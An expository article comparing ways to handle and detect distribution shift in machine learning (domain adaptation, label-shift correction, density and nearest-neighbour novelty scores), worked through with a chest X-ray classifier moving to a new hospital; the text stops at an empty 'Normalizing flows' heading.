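# Detecting unfamiliar inputs when deployment data differ from training data: domain adaptation, density estimation, online adaptation and one-class classification compared

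## How deployment data differ from training data, and what a detector must decide

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a trained model came from a different source than the model's training data. A model learns from a fixed set of examples drawn from the *training distribution*, and in use it receives inputs drawn from the *deployment distribution*. The two distributions often differ in practice, although much of machine learning assumes they are the same.

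In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed the difference between training and deployment data as one of five research problems. They worried about silent failures, such as a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a human. They wanted a model to perform well often on new data and to detect when it is performing badly. Refitting the model to the new data serves the first goal, while flagging unfamiliar inputs, so that a person or a more cautious system can take over, serves the second. A later survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), links particular causes of changed data to particular safety problems.

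### A classifier moves to a new hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own chest X-rays to label each one as clear, pneumonia, or effusion (fluid around the lungs). A second hospital then adopts the classifier. It uses a scanner from another manufacturer, sees older patients, more of whom have pneumonia, and treats a few people with tuberculosis, which is absent from the training data. Such differences are common. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a test of chest X-ray models across age groups, lists scanners, imaging protocols, institutions, patient populations and collection periods among the reasons medical datasets differ.

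Write x for the film and y for its right label. The probability of meeting a given film with a given label factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Covariate shift* means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. In the standard example, the new scanner produces darker or sharper films, which changes the mix of images but not the correct label for any given film.

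*Label shift* means that p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia may become more common while its appearance on X-rays stays the same. Lipton and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* with diagnosis in mind, because diseases cause symptoms.

Label shift changes p(y | x). Suppose 10% of patients at the training hospital had pneumonia, and an ambiguous film there meant a 50% chance of it. If 30% of patients at the new hospital have pneumonia, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, so the same film now means a 79% chance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold in special cases, for example when the film determines the label with certainty.

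The older patients bring some of each, since ageing changes how a healthy chest looks as well as how often it is ill.

The correct label for the same image can also change. For example, radiologists at the new hospital may write "pneumonia" for a faint shadow that radiologists at the training hospital would have called clear. p(y | x) then changes even if the X-rays look exactly as before. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) call this annotation shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*; others call it concept shift.

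Tuberculosis is a *new class*, meaning none of the three labels is right for it. A standard classifier cannot report this. Rudner and Toner (2024) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that its scores for the available labels must sum to one, so a classifier that reads handwritten postcodes still returns a digit when the page holds a squashed insect. Developers cannot simply add a "none of the above" label, because they lack data covering everything that might fall under it.

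Usage of these terms varies in the literature. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies the arrival of a pandemic disease as covariate shift, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treats new classes in general in much the same way. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a new scanner and a new disease call for different responses.

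### What to absorb and what to flag

The classifier should adapt to the new hospital's higher rate of pneumonia and different scanner. Label shift can be corrected by multiplying each predicted probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, as in the calculation above. The new frequencies might come from an epidemiological study or be estimated from unlabelled films. Correcting for a scanner change usually takes more work, such as normalising the images or refitting the model.

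Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for label shift (a change in how common the disease is) may badly degrade a model's stated probabilities when the real cause is the scanner. The two are easy to confuse because a scanner change can move the model's outputs in much the same way as label shift.

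Refitting also cannot be expected to handle every change. The *support* of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives any probability. Castro and colleagues note that learning under a change of population makes sense only if the training data cover the support of the deployment distribution, and that nothing guarantees performance on inputs the training data do not cover. If the new scanner only makes dark films more frequent, the model can learn from dark films already in the training hospital's archive, but if the scanner swaps black and white, the archive has no such films to learn from.

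When the labelling rule changes, neither refitting nor flagging helps. The films look the same, so nothing in them could trigger a flag, and unlabelled films contain no information about the new rule. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the rule changed, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data. Amodei and colleagues make the more general point that nobody can test whether p(y | x) has stayed fixed without seeing y.

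The detector needs to flag the tuberculosis films, because a classifier refitted with the same three labels would still mislabel them.

Researchers agree much less about whether a detector should flag the new scanner's films. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers agree that new classes are OOD but disagree about images with covariate shift, which some leave out of the test and others count as OOD. They propose tolerating these images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) do the same in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, reasoning that a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the counter-example of a vision system at night, which will probably perform worse even if every object on the road is familiar, so a warning would be useful.

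Both examples seem right and are compatible. Whether a detector should flag a changed film depends on whether the classifier can still classify it correctly, which a detector given only the film can only estimate.

### Four approaches

Four approaches divide this work between them. They differ first of all in what they need.

| Approach | What it is given | What it returns | At the new hospital |
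|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled deployment data | A model refitted once | Engineers gather a month of unlabelled films and refit the classifier before anyone relies on it |
| Online adaptation | A trained classifier and a stream of deployment inputs, usually without labels | A model that keeps changing | The classifier updates as films arrive |
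| Density estimation | Training inputs alone | An estimate of how probable each region of input space is, and from it a flag | Films that would have been improbable at the training hospital go to a radiologist |
| One-class classification | Training inputs alone | "Inside" or "outside" | Films outside a boundary around the training hospital's films go to a radiologist |

In their basic forms, domain adaptation and online adaptation do not flag unfamiliar films, so the tuberculosis patient gets one of the three labels however well the model is refitted. Density estimation and one-class classification can flag such films, but they do not improve the diagnoses, and they set the boundary of what counts as familiar before seeing any films from the new hospital.

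### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector usually computes a *novelty score* S(x), which is higher for less familiar inputs, and flags the input when S(x) reaches a threshold λ. (Some methods instead give less familiar inputs lower scores, as Valdenegro-Toro notes.) The *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it fails to flag. Raising λ lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

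The training hospital can control false alarms in advance by holding back some of its own films, scoring them, and setting λ at the 95th percentile of those scores. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% on similar films. The hospital has no tuberculosis films to hold back, so it cannot measure the miss rate until some arrive. The designers can estimate it earlier using substitute films, but the estimate depends on those films being representative.

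The discussion so far concerns one film at a time. Testing whether a whole batch of films differs from the training data is a separate problem, and pooling many films makes it easier. Roschewitz and colleagues ran such tests on mammograms, simulating scanner changes by varying the mix of six machines. With 250 examinations per batch, a test on the classifier's outputs detected only 25% of the changes, while tests on features from pretrained image networks detected at least 80%. However, a batch test cannot identify which patient the radiologist should look at.

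To compare detectors without fixing λ, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false-alarm rate as λ varies. The area has a simple meaning, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives with ties included:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a random unfamiliar input and S⁻ is the score of a random familiar one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The value depends on both the detector and the two sets of inputs. If the familiar inputs are chest X-rays without tuberculosis, a photograph of a cat is "far" from them and easy to detect, but an X-ray showing tuberculosis is "near", and the same detector may do far worse on it.

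A threshold can also stop working on new data while AUROC stays high. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it at Stanford and in Hanoi. Their AUROC measured how well the network ranked ill patients above healthy ones, not how well it detected novelty. Averaged over eight findings, it fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. But at the threshold tuned on NIH X-rays, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that the network caught fell from 42% to under 1%, because the scores had shifted even though the ranking had largely held. Novelty scores can shift in the same way.

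The other common summary is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. A detector that scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to their share of the test set. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested with one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones. For a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, a baseline that used the classifier's own confidence as its score had an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.59. Random scores would give an AUPRC of roughly 0.17.

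*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refutes the claim, made in many papers, that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever one class is rare. It shows that AUPRC can favour improvements for subgroups in which positives are already more common. It seems best to read both AUROC and AUPRC, with the share of unfamiliar inputs stated alongside.

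A third measure, often reported as "FPR at 95%", is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but its meaning varies because papers differ in which class they call positive. Hendrycks and colleagues call the unfamiliar inputs positive, so their figure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) calls the familiar inputs positive, so its figure is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Two papers from May 2026, *What Information Matters?* (2026) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), still use opposite meanings. The medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes the two, calling unfamiliar inputs positive but using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

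In a paper, "FPR at 95%" could mean either of two error rates, which can differ widely. Suppose familiar inputs have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs have scores that follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is then 0.81. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs misses 43% of unfamiliar ones, while one that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs also flags 90% of familiar ones.

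### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose the new hospital takes 10,000 films, 100 of which show tuberculosis, and uses a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector catches 95 of the 100 tuberculosis films and also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar films. Radiologists therefore receive 590 flagged films, of which 95, or 16%, show tuberculosis.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. With π for the share of unfamiliar inputs,

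precision = π (1 − miss rate) / [π (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) (false-alarm rate)]

If half the films were unfamiliar, as in a balanced test set, the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. When only one film in a hundred is unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 1% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged films show tuberculosis.

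Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting intruders in computer networks in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the false-alarm rates of machine-learning intrusion detectors had improved only slightly since then.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on financial data by checking a rule that marks sudden price moves as economic announcements against the official record. On scheduled Federal Reserve meeting dates, where every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detections was false. On first Fridays of the month, where 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false. On a wider range of business days, where about 10% of candidates were real, 82% of detections were false, an error rate that validation on the meeting dates alone would not have revealed.

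A harmless change in the familiar inputs can make a larger share of the flags false alarms. If the new scanner's films look odd enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the hospital gets 2,075 flags instead of 590. The same 95 flags are tuberculosis cases, but they now make up less than 5% of the total.

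## Domain adaptation: refit the model to unlabelled deployment data

Domain adaptation refits a model to unlabelled deployment data so that it performs well in deployment. Researchers usually call the training distribution the *source* and the deployment distribution the *target*.

The argument for adaptation is that most changes in the data are harmless. At the new hospital, the scanner alters all 10,000 films, while tuberculosis appears in 100. A detector that flags films because of the scanner mostly sends radiologists films that show nothing new, without making the classifier any better at reading them. A classifier refitted to the new scanner could read them. A useful system should keep working through such changes, because people start to ignore a detector that constantly raises false alarms.

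Refitting can also be expected to work because the old labels often still apply. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. The new user's mail looks different, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam, so the old labels are still informative. Unlabelled data are also easy to collect. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) notes that hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides during normal operation, whereas labelling them takes painstaking work by pathologists.

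### Importance weighting

Suppose only the mix of films has changed, so that covariate shift holds. Shimodaira proposed in 2000 that a model's designers should count each training example in proportion to how much more common it is in deployment:

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

The average loss in deployment is the sum of p_deploy(x) p(y | x) loss(x, y) over all films and labels. Since p_deploy(x) equals w(x) p_train(x), this sum is also an average over the training distribution, with each example's loss multiplied by w(x). The training hospital has labels for the training examples, so it can compute this average.

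If dark films make up 10% of the training archive and 40% of the new hospital's films, each dark film gets a weight of 4 and every other film a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Fitting the model to the weighted archive is then like fitting it to an archive with the new hospital's mix.

In practice, w(x) is unknown and has to be estimated. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them can make the weight badly wrong, because a small error in a small denominator causes a large error in the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, call that approach naive and estimate the ratio directly. Another option is to train a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' films apart. If it is trained on equal numbers from each and assigns a film an 80% probability of coming from the new hospital, that film's weight is 0.8/0.2,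 or 4.

Weighting fails where there are no training data. If p_train(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the archive has no film to weight. Weighting also works poorly where training data are scarce. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training films resemble half of the new hospital's films. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 500, and the rest get about 0.5. The weighted archive then has an effective sample size of about 40 films, using the usual formula of n divided by the average squared weight.

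Tuberculosis films fall in or near such a gap. The training films that look most like them get higher weights but keep their old labels, so the refit puts more emphasis on pneumonia films that resemble tuberculosis.

Weighting can also do harm when data are plentiful. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a pair of cases on a line from 0 to 1. For one parameter value, training inputs are spread evenly along the line and are positive up to 0.7, negative from 0.7 to 0.9, and positive again from 0.9 to 1. The classifier must use a single cutoff and label everything below it positive. Its best cutoff on the training data is 0.7, which misclassifies the last tenth of the line, where all the deployment inputs lie.

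If they are positive there, as in training, the unweighted classifier gets every deployment input wrong and the weighted one gets every input right. If they are negative there, the results swap. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data are identical in the two cases, so no amount of either could tell the designers whether to weight. (Covariate shift fails in the case where weighting hurts, but checking that takes labels.)

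### Correcting for label shift

When the classes change in frequency but not in appearance, the designers need only one number per class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* shows how to estimate these numbers from the classifier's mistakes.

Take a classifier that says "positive" for 90% of positives and 20% of negatives. The designers measure these rates on held-out training data, and for several classes they form a table called a confusion matrix. Under label shift the rates carry over to the new hospital, since each class still looks the same and the classifier has not changed. If a share π of the new inputs is positive, the share that the classifier calls positive must be

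0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.7π

The hospital can measure the left side without labels. If the classifier labels 48% of the new films as positive, then π = (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.40. With 20% positives in training, each positive training example gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2 and each negative one a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and the designers refit the model with these weights. With more classes, they find the new class proportions by solving a set of linear equations, one per class.

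The method is attractive because the classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but it must respond differently to each class. If it labelled 55% of positives and 45% of negatives as positive, the divisor would be 0.1 instead of 0.7, and a sampling error of one percentage point in the count would cause a ten-point error in π. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth as both data sets grow, and they credit epidemiologists with an earlier version from 1966.

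Their proof assumes that p(x | y) has not changed, that the confusion matrix is invertible, and that every class present in deployment was also present in training. The designers can check invertibility on training data. A new class violates the last assumption, and the designers may be unable to detect it from the unlabelled films.

Suppose nothing has changed at the new hospital except that 10% of its inputs belong to a new class, which the classifier always calls positive. Among the known inputs, 20% are positive, as before. The classifier therefore calls 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 34% of the known inputs positive, and over all inputs the share is

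0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.406

The correction gives (0.406 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.29. This implies that positives have risen from 20% to 29%, which is believable and raises no alarm. In fact, 18% of all inputs are positive, 72% are negative and 10% are neither.

The mistake also affects familiar inputs. The correction raises the assumed share of positives, which multiplies the model's odds of "positive" by about 1.67, so a familiar input that should get a 50% probability gets 63%.

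Lipton and colleagues also offer a statistical test for label shift, which compares the classifier's outputs on the two data sets. With enough inputs, it would detect the change from 34% to 40.6%. But the test assumes that label shift is the only possible change, so a positive result would seem to confirm that the correction was needed. The estimate would be obviously wrong only if it fell outside the range from 0 to 100%, and in this example that wouldn't happen until the new class made up about 85% of all inputs.

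### Learning features that look alike

A new scanner may change every film in ways that neither kind of weighting can undo. A third approach changes the features that the classifier uses, and aims to make the two hospitals' films indistinguishable on them. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) does this with a three-part network. A feature extractor turns each film into a list of numbers, which a label classifier uses to predict the diagnosis and a discriminator uses to predict which hospital the film came from.

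Each training step works as follows:

1. The extractor processes a batch of labelled training films and unlabelled deployment films.
2. The label classifier adjusts to make fewer mistakes on the training films.
3. The discriminator adjusts to guess the hospital better.
4. The extractor adjusts in two directions at once, to help the label classifier and to hinder the discriminator.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the discriminator makes this easy to implement in ordinary training software. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back, so each update pushes the extractor towards features that make the discriminator less accurate. If the process succeeds, the features no longer encode the scanner's brightness but still encode the shadow of pneumonia.

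Unfortunately the discriminator has no notion of which differences are harmless. Tuberculosis appears only at the new hospital, so signs of it are a perfectly good clue to a film's origin, and the extractor has an incentive to remove them. A detector that worked on the adapted features could lose exactly the evidence it needed. (Variants exist that try to leave new classes out of the matching.)

### An error bound with one unmeasurable term

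The theory behind this approach is a bound on the deployment error of a classifier h, proved by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues for two-class problems. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow, it is

ε_deploy(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d + λ*

Here ε_train(h) is the error on the training distribution, and d is a measure of how different the two sets of inputs look to classifiers of the chosen kind. To be exact, ½d is the largest possible change, between the two distributions, in how often two such classifiers disagree. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error, training plus deployment, that any single classifier of that kind can achieve. (The original writes it λ; the star keeps it apart from the detection threshold.)

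To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. On deployment data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment is at most their disagreement rate in training plus ½d. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_train(h) plus the training error of h*. Adding these up gives the bound.

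The hospital can measure the training error with its labels. It can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to distinguish training films from deployment films and measuring its accuracy. The discriminator in adversarial training is trained to make the same distinction. But λ* includes an error on deployment data, so measuring it requires deployment labels, and a hospital with enough of those could measure ε_deploy(h) directly and wouldn't need the bound.

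The bound is therefore most useful when there is independent reason to think that one classifier could be accurate at both hospitals. With a training error of 5% and a half-divergence of 10%, the deployment error is at most 15% plus λ*. If λ* is 2%, the limit is 17%, which is a helpful guarantee, but if λ* is 90%, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

The error caused by a new class is included in this last term, λ*. If 10% of deployment inputs belong to none of the available classes, every classifier gets at least that 10% wrong, so λ* is at least 0.10. The inequality still holds, but the error that matters most here is in the one term that nobody can estimate from unlabelled data.

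*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simple example that λ* may not stay small while adversarial training drives the other two terms down. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. One rule, "positive between −½ and 1½", classifies everything correctly, so λ* starts at zero.

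Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator could tell them apart. But the training positives lie in the upper half and the deployment positives in the lower half. At every point, any classifier is right about one set and wrong about the other, so its two error rates sum to 1. A classifier with no training error therefore gets every deployment input wrong. The alignment has raised λ* from 0 to 1, but neither of the quantities being minimised reflects this increase.

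This example relies on an unlucky extractor, but when class frequencies differ, any extractor that aligns the features forces errors. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) notes that if the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, so do the predictions. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 30% at the other. If a classifier diagnoses the same share of patients at both, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. For these frequencies, it is only about 2 points.

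They also trained adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition from one collection of images to another with a different mix of digits. Accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the old collection kept improving. It would be sensible to stop training at the peak, but finding it requires labels for the new collection.

### What no adaptation method can guarantee

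Ben-David, Luu and colleagues examine three assumptions used to justify adaptation: the two sets of inputs look similar (small d), one classifier does well on both (small λ*), and covariate shift holds. By the bound above, small d and small λ* together are enough. Their two theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either one, even with a better algorithm.

An example shows why a small λ* is needed. Many points are equally spaced along a line, with training inputs, all negative, at the odd positions and deployment inputs at the even ones. Classifiers with a single cutoff can barely separate odd positions from even ones, so d is tiny. Covariate shift holds whatever the deployment labels are, because no point belongs to both sets and so none can have conflicting labels.

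The deployment inputs might be all negative or all positive. A learner receives the same data either way and returns the same classifier, whose error rates in the two cases sum to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time. The theorem is that for any learner and samples of any size, some labelling rule consistent with the assumptions gives a deployment error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and small λ* are not enough without small d.

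These are worst-case results. Real labels do not usually alternate between neighbouring points, and the same paper acknowledges that adaptation clearly works in practice. The results do not rule out success under assumptions that fit a particular problem better, such as that similar films tend to have the same diagnosis. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find settings where unlabelled deployment data provably help, but they also find that even under very strong assumptions the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

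The theorems show that the data alone cannot guarantee that adaptation will work, though it still can. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares this to causal inference, where success also often depends on assumptions about things nobody can observe. Someone has to know enough about scanners and lungs to say that the assumption is reasonable.

### How much adaptation gains in practice

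The 2021 study by Sagawa and colleagues remains one of the most informative tests because it used changes that occur in practice. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets, including tumours at different hospitals, animals at different camera traps and satellite images from different years. In more than 600 experiments, they tuned each method separately and compared the methods with standard training on the labelled data alone.

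Domain adaptation clearly succeeded on two of the eight data sets. In the tumour test, a model is trained to label small patches of lymph-node slides as tumour or normal tissue, then tested on slides from a new hospital. In the satellite test, it is trained to identify land use in images taken before 2013, then tested on later ones. The satellite figures are for the region of the world where the model performed worst.

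| Method | Use of unlabelled deployment images | Tumour accuracy | Land-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| CORAL | Match the means and covariances of the features | 77.9% | 34.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | Make the features fool a discriminator | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| Pseudo-Label | Train on the model's own predictions, updated every batch | 67.7% | 33.7% |
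| FixMatch | The same, plus consistent predictions on distorted copies | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | Finish training a teacher, then train a student on its predictions | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| SwAV | Learn features from the images first, then train on the labels | 91.4% | 36.3% |

Adversarial training lost almost 14 points at the new hospital, while SwAV gained more than 9. Results varied widely between repeated runs for plain training (standard deviation 7.4 points) and adversarial training (9.2), but much less for SwAV (2.0). Distorting the colours and shapes of the training images, which imitates differences in staining among other things, had already raised plain training from 70.8% to 82.0%. That gain is larger than SwAV's and needed no deployment data.

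On the other six data sets, no method clearly beat plain training, and all of them did worse than plain training at predicting wealth from satellite images. The gains that did occur were small compared with those that labels would have given. A model trained with the true labels of the extra satellite images reached 58.7% in the worst region, while the best adapted model reached 37.8%.

All the methods except CORAL beat plain training on a standard academic test of adapting from photographs to sketches, so they were not simply broken. Success on sketches does not seem to predict success at a new hospital. Success at a new hospital is also little evidence of how a method handles new classes, since every patch in the tumour test was either tumour or normal tissue.

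Later benchmarks suggest that some published gains are also inflated. *UDA-Bench* (2024) took the published code for several methods, switched off the adaptation and trained on the training data alone. The accuracies should have matched, but they differed between code bases, so part of a method's reported gain may come from code that was more accurate before any adaptation.

Tuning is another reason reported results can be too optimistic. Every method has settings to choose, and choosing them by accuracy on deployment data requires labels, which adaptation is supposed to do without. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) designed *SKADA-Bench* around this problem, testing 20 classical methods and 3 deep ones on 12 data sets with 51 changes between training and deployment. They chose settings using scores that need no deployment labels, and found a clear gap between these results and those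 from tuning with labels. They also note that deep adaptation methods did much worse under realistic tuning in earlier benchmarks.

The newer *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) is a collection of data sets with images repainted in different styles. Its adaptation benchmark uses five of these data sets, and a model might train on pictures in a cloud style and adapt to Chinese painting. The large number of styles makes the comparisons less noisy. But a change of style with the same classes is about the most favourable change for adaptation, and it is closer to the sketch test than to deployment in a hospital.

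Evidence on more realistic changes comes from a related problem, domain generalisation, in which a model must handle new conditions without seeing any deployment data in advance. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compared specialised methods with plain training across four kinds of change, including new kitchens and new languages, and found only marginal gains. This result may not apply to domain adaptation, which does use deployment data.

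The label-free scores used for tuning also have a weakness when the deployment data contain new classes. Prediction entropy, one of the scores that Lalou and colleagues test, measures how uncertain the model is on deployment inputs, so tuning by it favours settings that make the model more certain. A model that confidently classified every tuberculosis film as pneumonia would do very well on this score.

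## Density estimation: flag inputs that are improbable under the training data

Density estimation leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check on its inputs. The designers estimate how densely the training films fill each region of input space, and the detector flags new films that fall in sparse regions.

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued for flagging improbable inputs, using the example of a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Industry was slow to adopt such networks because it was hard to show they would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of errors. Badly wrong outputs would have shown up during training for inputs similar to many training examples, but the output could be anything where there were no examples.

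The main advantage of density estimation is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. A hospital that never thought of tuberculosis can still flag it, along with corrupted files and X-rays of feet, as long as these inputs fall in regions where training films were rare. The method can also flag the first unfamiliar film that arrives.

The detector flags x when p_train(x) falls below a cutoff. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, describe one way to set the cutoff so that the detector accepts the densest region holding, say, 95% of the probability. No region with that much probability is smaller, so this choice makes the flagged region as large as possible.

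There is a theorem behind the rule, though it brings back a guess about the unfamiliar inputs. Bishop treated detection as a choice between two distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, the best detector at any given false-alarm rate is one that thresholds the ratio

r(x) = p(x | unfamiliar) / p_train(x)

If unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere in input space, the numerator is constant, so ranking by r is the same as ranking by low density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that no other score has a higher AUROC under this assumption.

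### Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates

A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps. For n examples x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, it is

p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and h is its width, called the *bandwidth*. The estimate is nonparametric because it assumes no fixed shape for the overall distribution.

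Suppose four training films have an average brightness of 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the bandwidth h is 1. At brightness 5, the four bumps have heights of 0.24, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.24, and the density is their average, 0.32. At brightness 8, the density is only 0.016, about 20 times lower. With h = 0.5 it would be almost 7,000 times lower at 8 than at 5, and with h = 3 only 1.6 times lower. Too small a bandwidth makes every new film look unfamiliar, and too large a bandwidth hides real differences. Designers often choose the bandwidth that gives the highest density to training films held back from the estimate.

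Nearest-neighbour methods let the width vary from place to place. Let r_k(x) be the distance from x to its kth closest training example. A ball of that radius around x holds k of the n examples, which suggests the estimate

p̂(x) = k / (n c_d r_k(x)ᵈ)

where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Only r_k differs between inputs, so a detector can skip the formula and use the distance itself as the novelty score.

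A single distance cutoff works poorly when some familiar inputs are more varied than others. Suppose adult films in the archive lie about 0.1 apart and the rarer infant films about 1 apart. A film 0.5 from the nearest adult films is unusual for an adult, but it is still closer to its neighbours than a typical infant film is.

The *local outlier factor*, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, handles this by comparing each input with its own neighbours:

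LOF(x) = (average local density of the k neighbours of x) / (local density of x)

Local density is roughly one divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. The full definition also sets a minimum on each distance, which makes the score more stable inside tight clusters. The odd film scores about (1/0.1) / (1/0.5) = 5, while a typical infant film scores about 1, although a plain density threshold would have flagged the infant film first.

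### The curse of dimensionality

The number of examples that a kernel estimate needs grows very fast with the number of dimensions. Smoothing over a width h flattens the peaks of the density, which for a smooth density adds a squared error proportional to h⁴. Chance adds a variance proportional to 1/(n hᵈ), because only about n hᵈ examples lie close enough to x to count. With the best choice of h, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

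n^(−4/(4+d))

Halving the error in a density estimate takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension and 11 times as many in ten. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, the multiplier has 232 digits.

Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* gives the sample sizes needed for an easy case, estimating the height of a standard bell curve at its centre. Keeping the expected squared error below 10% of the squared height takes 4 examples in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that histograms and kernel estimates often fail in very high dimensions.

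But a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, which can be much easier than estimating their densities. Järve and colleagues compared detectors on the features that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, computes just before it assigns a label. Across six tests, AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 for kernel density estimates and from 0.80 to 0.93 for nearest-neighbour distance. The kernel estimates may have done worse because a single bandwidth had to suit both crowded and sparse regions.

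### Normalizing flows

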